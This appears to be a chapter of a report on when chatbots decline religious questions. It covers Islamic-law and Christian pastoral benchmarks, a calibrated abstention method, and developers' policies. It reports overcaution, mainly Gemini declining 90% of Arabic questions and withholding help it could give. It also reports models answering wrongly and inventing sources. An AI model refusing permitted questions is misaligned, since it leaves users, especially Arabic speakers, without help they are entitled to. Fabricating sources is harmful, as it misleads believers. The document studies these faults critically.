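Atif and colleagues tested whether models decline questions of Islamic law when they should. Their test set, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly about worship but also about marriage and divorce. They built it from an encyclopedia published in Kuwait that sets out the rulings of the four main Sunni schools. Each question has an answer for every school in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs.

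Muslim jurists disagree about whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet held one for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia. Hanafi and Maliki jurists consider that a privilege reserved for the Prophet, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow everyone to do it.

Six models first answered all the questions without any special encouragement to decline:

| Model | English, fully correct | English, wrong | Arabic, fully correct | Arabic, wrong |
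|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| ALLaM | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% | 39% | 7% | 47% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Every model gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, even though the questions came from an Arabic book. But GPT-4o's share of wrong answers rose by only two percentage points, so most of the drop in its fully correct answers was matched by a rise in partly correct ones. Atif and colleagues note that an answer could lose marks for including relevant but unrequested information. The gap between the languages may therefore exaggerate how much less accurate GPT-4o was in Arabic.

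Gemini, like GPT-4o, did better on the Hanafi school than on the Maliki one. Atif and colleagues report that Gemini performed more evenly, but in their English results it answered 50% of Hanafi questions and 34% of Maliki questions fully correctly, nearly as large a gap as GPT-4o's. They suspect that the web has more Hanafi material. The answer key could also be more accurate for the Hanafi school, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several of the Hanafi entries.

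GPT-4o may have had an advantage over the other models because it drafted the questions and answers from the encyclopedia and also marked the results. People reviewed the drafts, and GPT-4o's marks agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers, especially in English, but some of its lead could come from phrasing its answers like the ones it had drafted.

For the second experiment, Atif and colleagues took a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language, and tried two prompts on the three best models. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt "or you will go to jail". The strict prompt repeated the warning and added that the developer would be "imprisoned and fined" for its mistakes. These are the rates that Atif and colleagues give in their discussion of the results:

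| Model | Language and prompt | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English, basic | 0% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini | English, basic | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Fanar | English, basic | 25% | Not stated | 48% |
| Gemini | Arabic, basic | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Fanar | English, strict | 4% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic, strict | 38% | Not stated | 30% |
| Gemini | Arabic, strict | 90% | Not stated | Not stated |
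| Fanar | Arabic, strict | 84% | Not stated | Not stated |

The percentages are approximate. Gemini's English percentages add up to 105%, and its 1% error rate in Arabic can't be exact because one answer out of 48 is about 2%.

GPT-4o was the more accurate model in the first experiment, but under the basic prompt in English it answered every question and got nearly half wrong. Gemini made almost no mistakes in Arabic because it declined nearly every question. In the first experiment, 77% of Gemini's Arabic answers were at least partly correct, so it probably withheld useful information in many of the cases where it declined.

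Under the decision rule with c at 1, GPT-4o's English answers are worth about 0.11 per question and Gemini's 0.05. With c at 9, both are worth less than −3, so a program that always said "I don't know" would do better than either. Even in Arabic, where Gemini gives nine right answers for every wrong one, it only just reaches the 90% threshold, and that result depends on about five answers.

The refusals also had little to do with how accurately the models answered. Gemini declined 90% of questions in Arabic and 20% of the same questions in English, although its rate of wrong answers in the first experiment was only seven percentage points higher in Arabic. Fanar's refusal rate in English fell from 25% to 4% after the stricter warning. Threatening a model with jail changes how often it declines, but doesn't reliably make it decline the questions it would get wrong.

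OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Google has released newer versions of Gemini, so the rates for today's models will be different. A developer who relies on a written instruction to decline should still test it in every language the chatbot supports.

### Declining when several models disagree

Rushdi and colleagues developed a method that measures a model's uncertainty without asking the model how confident it is. They applied it to IslamicEval's task of correcting misquoted verses and hadith.

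For each quotation, they collect seven outputs from language models of different families. They took some of these from outputs others had released and generated the rest themselves. The system's answer is the majority answer, and its doubt score is the share of outputs that disagree with it. If the score is too high, the system declines to answer. For example, if six outputs correct a quotation to Quran 5:42 and one gives another verse, the doubt score is 1/7. If four say that no such text exists and three name different verses, it is 3/7.

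The threshold comes from data with known answers, which Rushdi and colleagues split 60/40 for calibration. They used a Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at some threshold and gets three wrong, an error rate of 6%. That rate may be low by chance, and the 95% upper limit is about 15%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors would have to choose a stricter threshold or collect more data. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so Rushdi and colleagues made the limit stricter.

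On the competition's practice data, the system declined 44% of the quotations and got 94% of the rest right. Out of 100 quotations, it would give about 53 right answers and three wrong ones, and leave 44 for a person to check. With c at 9, that scores about 0.22 per quotation, clearly better than declining them all. The system needed to decline only 14% to beat the competition score that Rushdi and colleagues used for comparison. But they couldn't run their system on the same test, because the competition's test answers aren't public.

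The bound covers the average error rate, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular verse is right. It also holds only if future quotations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A developer who switches to a new model, or applies the method to Buddhist sutras, would have to recalibrate it. If all seven outputs repeat the same popular misquotation, the doubt score is zero.

The 94% may also overstate how well the system works. In the competition's test set, "no such text" was usually the right response. If the practice data were similar, the system could have reached a high score by answering those cases and declining many that needed a repair. Such a system would still be useful for removing invented verses, but less useful for finding what the chatbot should have quoted.

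### Instructions for pastoral questions

Some religious questions call for a referral to a human even if the chatbot can quote every relevant verse accurately. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the Bible says after their spouse tells them that the church's teaching on submission means staying in a situation that feels unsafe. An accurate quotation from Ephesians about wives and husbands could make the danger worse.

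Chao's benchmark has 120 Christian scenarios. Some concern core beliefs such as the Trinity. Others concern disputes between churches, such as infant baptism, or less certain matters such as the end times. The last group covers personal situations such as abuse, grief and addiction. With variants, these came to 157 prompts, which Chao gave to 14 models under four sets of instructions, producing 157 × 14 × 4 = 8,792 scored answers:

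- **No guidance:** the model answered as it normally would.
- **General guidance:** the model had to cite only what it could support, leave decisions to the user, and recommend help in cases of danger, abuse or severe distress.
- **Guidance plus preferences:** the model also learned which Christian tradition the user followed.
- **Guidance plus comparison:** the model also had to present serious disagreements among Christians.

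Three AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Instructions | Overall | Recommending help when needed | Consistency when the question changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 87.2 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| General guidance | 91.1 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Guidance plus preferences | 90.9 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Guidance plus comparison | 89.0 | 92.8 | 95.9 |

All 14 models did better with general guidance than without it, and the largest gain was in recommending help. The judges found 25 unguided answers that failed to recommend help someone needed. That is about 1% of all unguided answers, but many scenarios didn't call for a referral. If only the personal scenarios called for one, the rate would be closer to 4%.

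Asking the model for comparisons worked well for disputes between churches, where users want to know how traditions differ. But the judges also found false claims about sources in 54 answers, the most common fault under those instructions. A model that shows pastors several interpretations side by side, as many of them want, may therefore invent some of its sources.

Chao had no human reviewers yet, which is a serious weakness. As a partial check, GPT-5.4 played five reviewers from different Christian traditions and rescored a sample of the answers. It was stricter than the judges in 92% of cases. It marked unguided answers down by 6.5 points on average, guided ones by 9.0 and comparisons by 12.3. Applying those differences to the main results reduces general guidance's overall gain from 4.0 points to about 1.5, and makes comparison about four points worse than no guidance. This rough calculation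 rests on 30 scenarios, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the models being tested.

The improvement in recommending help is more convincing, because it is large and the simulated reviewers agreed closely on that measure. It is also expected, since the guidance was to recommend help and the reviewers rewarded models for doing so. The measure covers whether models recommended help, not whether anyone got it. It also didn't apply to scenarios where nobody needed a referral, so we can't tell from it whether guided models also sent too many people with ordinary questions to a pastor.

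### What refusal costs

The decision rule assumes that silence is worth 0, but silence can do harm too. If it costs s, a chatbot should answer when:

p > (c − s) / (1 + c)

A Muslim in a town without a mosque, or a Christian whose only pastor is a relative of the person they fear, may lose a lot when a chatbot declines. With c at 9 and s at 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. But c could also be higher for these people, because nobody may be there to correct a wrong answer. If c rises to 19 with s still at 2, the threshold goes back up to 85%. Having no access to clergy is therefore a reason to give people more help, but it doesn't by itself justify riskier answers.

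When a chatbot declines to answer, it can often still help the user without raising the risk of error. It can link to a hadith collection instead of quoting a hadith, or describe how the schools disagree and ask which one the user follows. Atif and colleagues argue that abstaining isn't enough for questions about money and contracts, because a competent adviser would notice what information is missing and ask for it. The woman asking about her divorce might need to say exactly what her husband said and whether he had divorced her before.

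Refusing to discuss religion is most dangerous when a religious question conceals a crisis. The man who asked QuranGPT whether he could beat his wife needed a clear answer, and she may have needed protection. A refusal alone would not have discouraged him. Someone who asks whether God forgives suicide may be studying theology or planning to die. In both cases, a chatbot can ask whether anyone is in danger and give details of a crisis service without ruling on doctrine.

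The referral has to suit the problem. A scholar is the right person to ask whether a divorce is valid, but someone in danger needs emergency services or a refuge first. Sending an abused wife back to the church whose teaching her husband is using against her could put her at greater risk. The models in the AllFaith study had the opposite fault of leaving out clergy, whom many believers would want to ask.

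Uneven refusals are also unfair. Gemini declined 90% of questions in Arabic and 20% in English, so people who can only ask in Arabic would get far less help from it.

### What developers' rules say about religion

The two companies with the most detailed public rules both discourage blanket refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, has a section headed "No topic is off limits". It says a model should never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive or controversial. On moral questions, the model should generally give relevant context, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a side. It should also describe less mainstream religious traditions respectfully and in context.

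These defaults fit OpenAI's later statement that AI shouldn't be an arbiter of religious truth, but they don't settle what to do about a doubtful quotation. The general rules about avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty are more relevant to that. Under another section, models should support people's ties to the wider world, which is a reason to mention a user's congregation or family. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

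OpenAI has since revised the rules in ways that matter for religious questions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Researchers could check the update's effect by repeating the false-premise questions from the test of Islamic law.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to acknowledge uncertainty and avoid sounding more confident than they are. It also criticises vague answers given to avoid controversy, and warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. By default, Claude suggests professional help when people discuss personal struggles. Users can turn this off if they just want to vent and show no signs of risk.

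The constitution also lets Claude answer within a framework that is clear from the context. It gives the example of explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Claude could likewise explain what Catholics believe about purgatory without saying whether purgatory exists. This doesn't excuse an invented source, because a made-up canon is false within Catholicism too.

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change some of these defaults. A Catholic publisher could have a model answer from a Catholic point of view, and a business can give Claude a different name and personality. Anthropic doesn't allow a business to make Claude claim to be human when someone sincerely asks whether it is, or give users false information that could deceive them. A chatbot that says it is Krishna doesn't claim to be human, so only the broader ban on deception would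 apply. Neither company's rules cover the small open models from other developers, which produced many of the invented verses in the inheritance tests.
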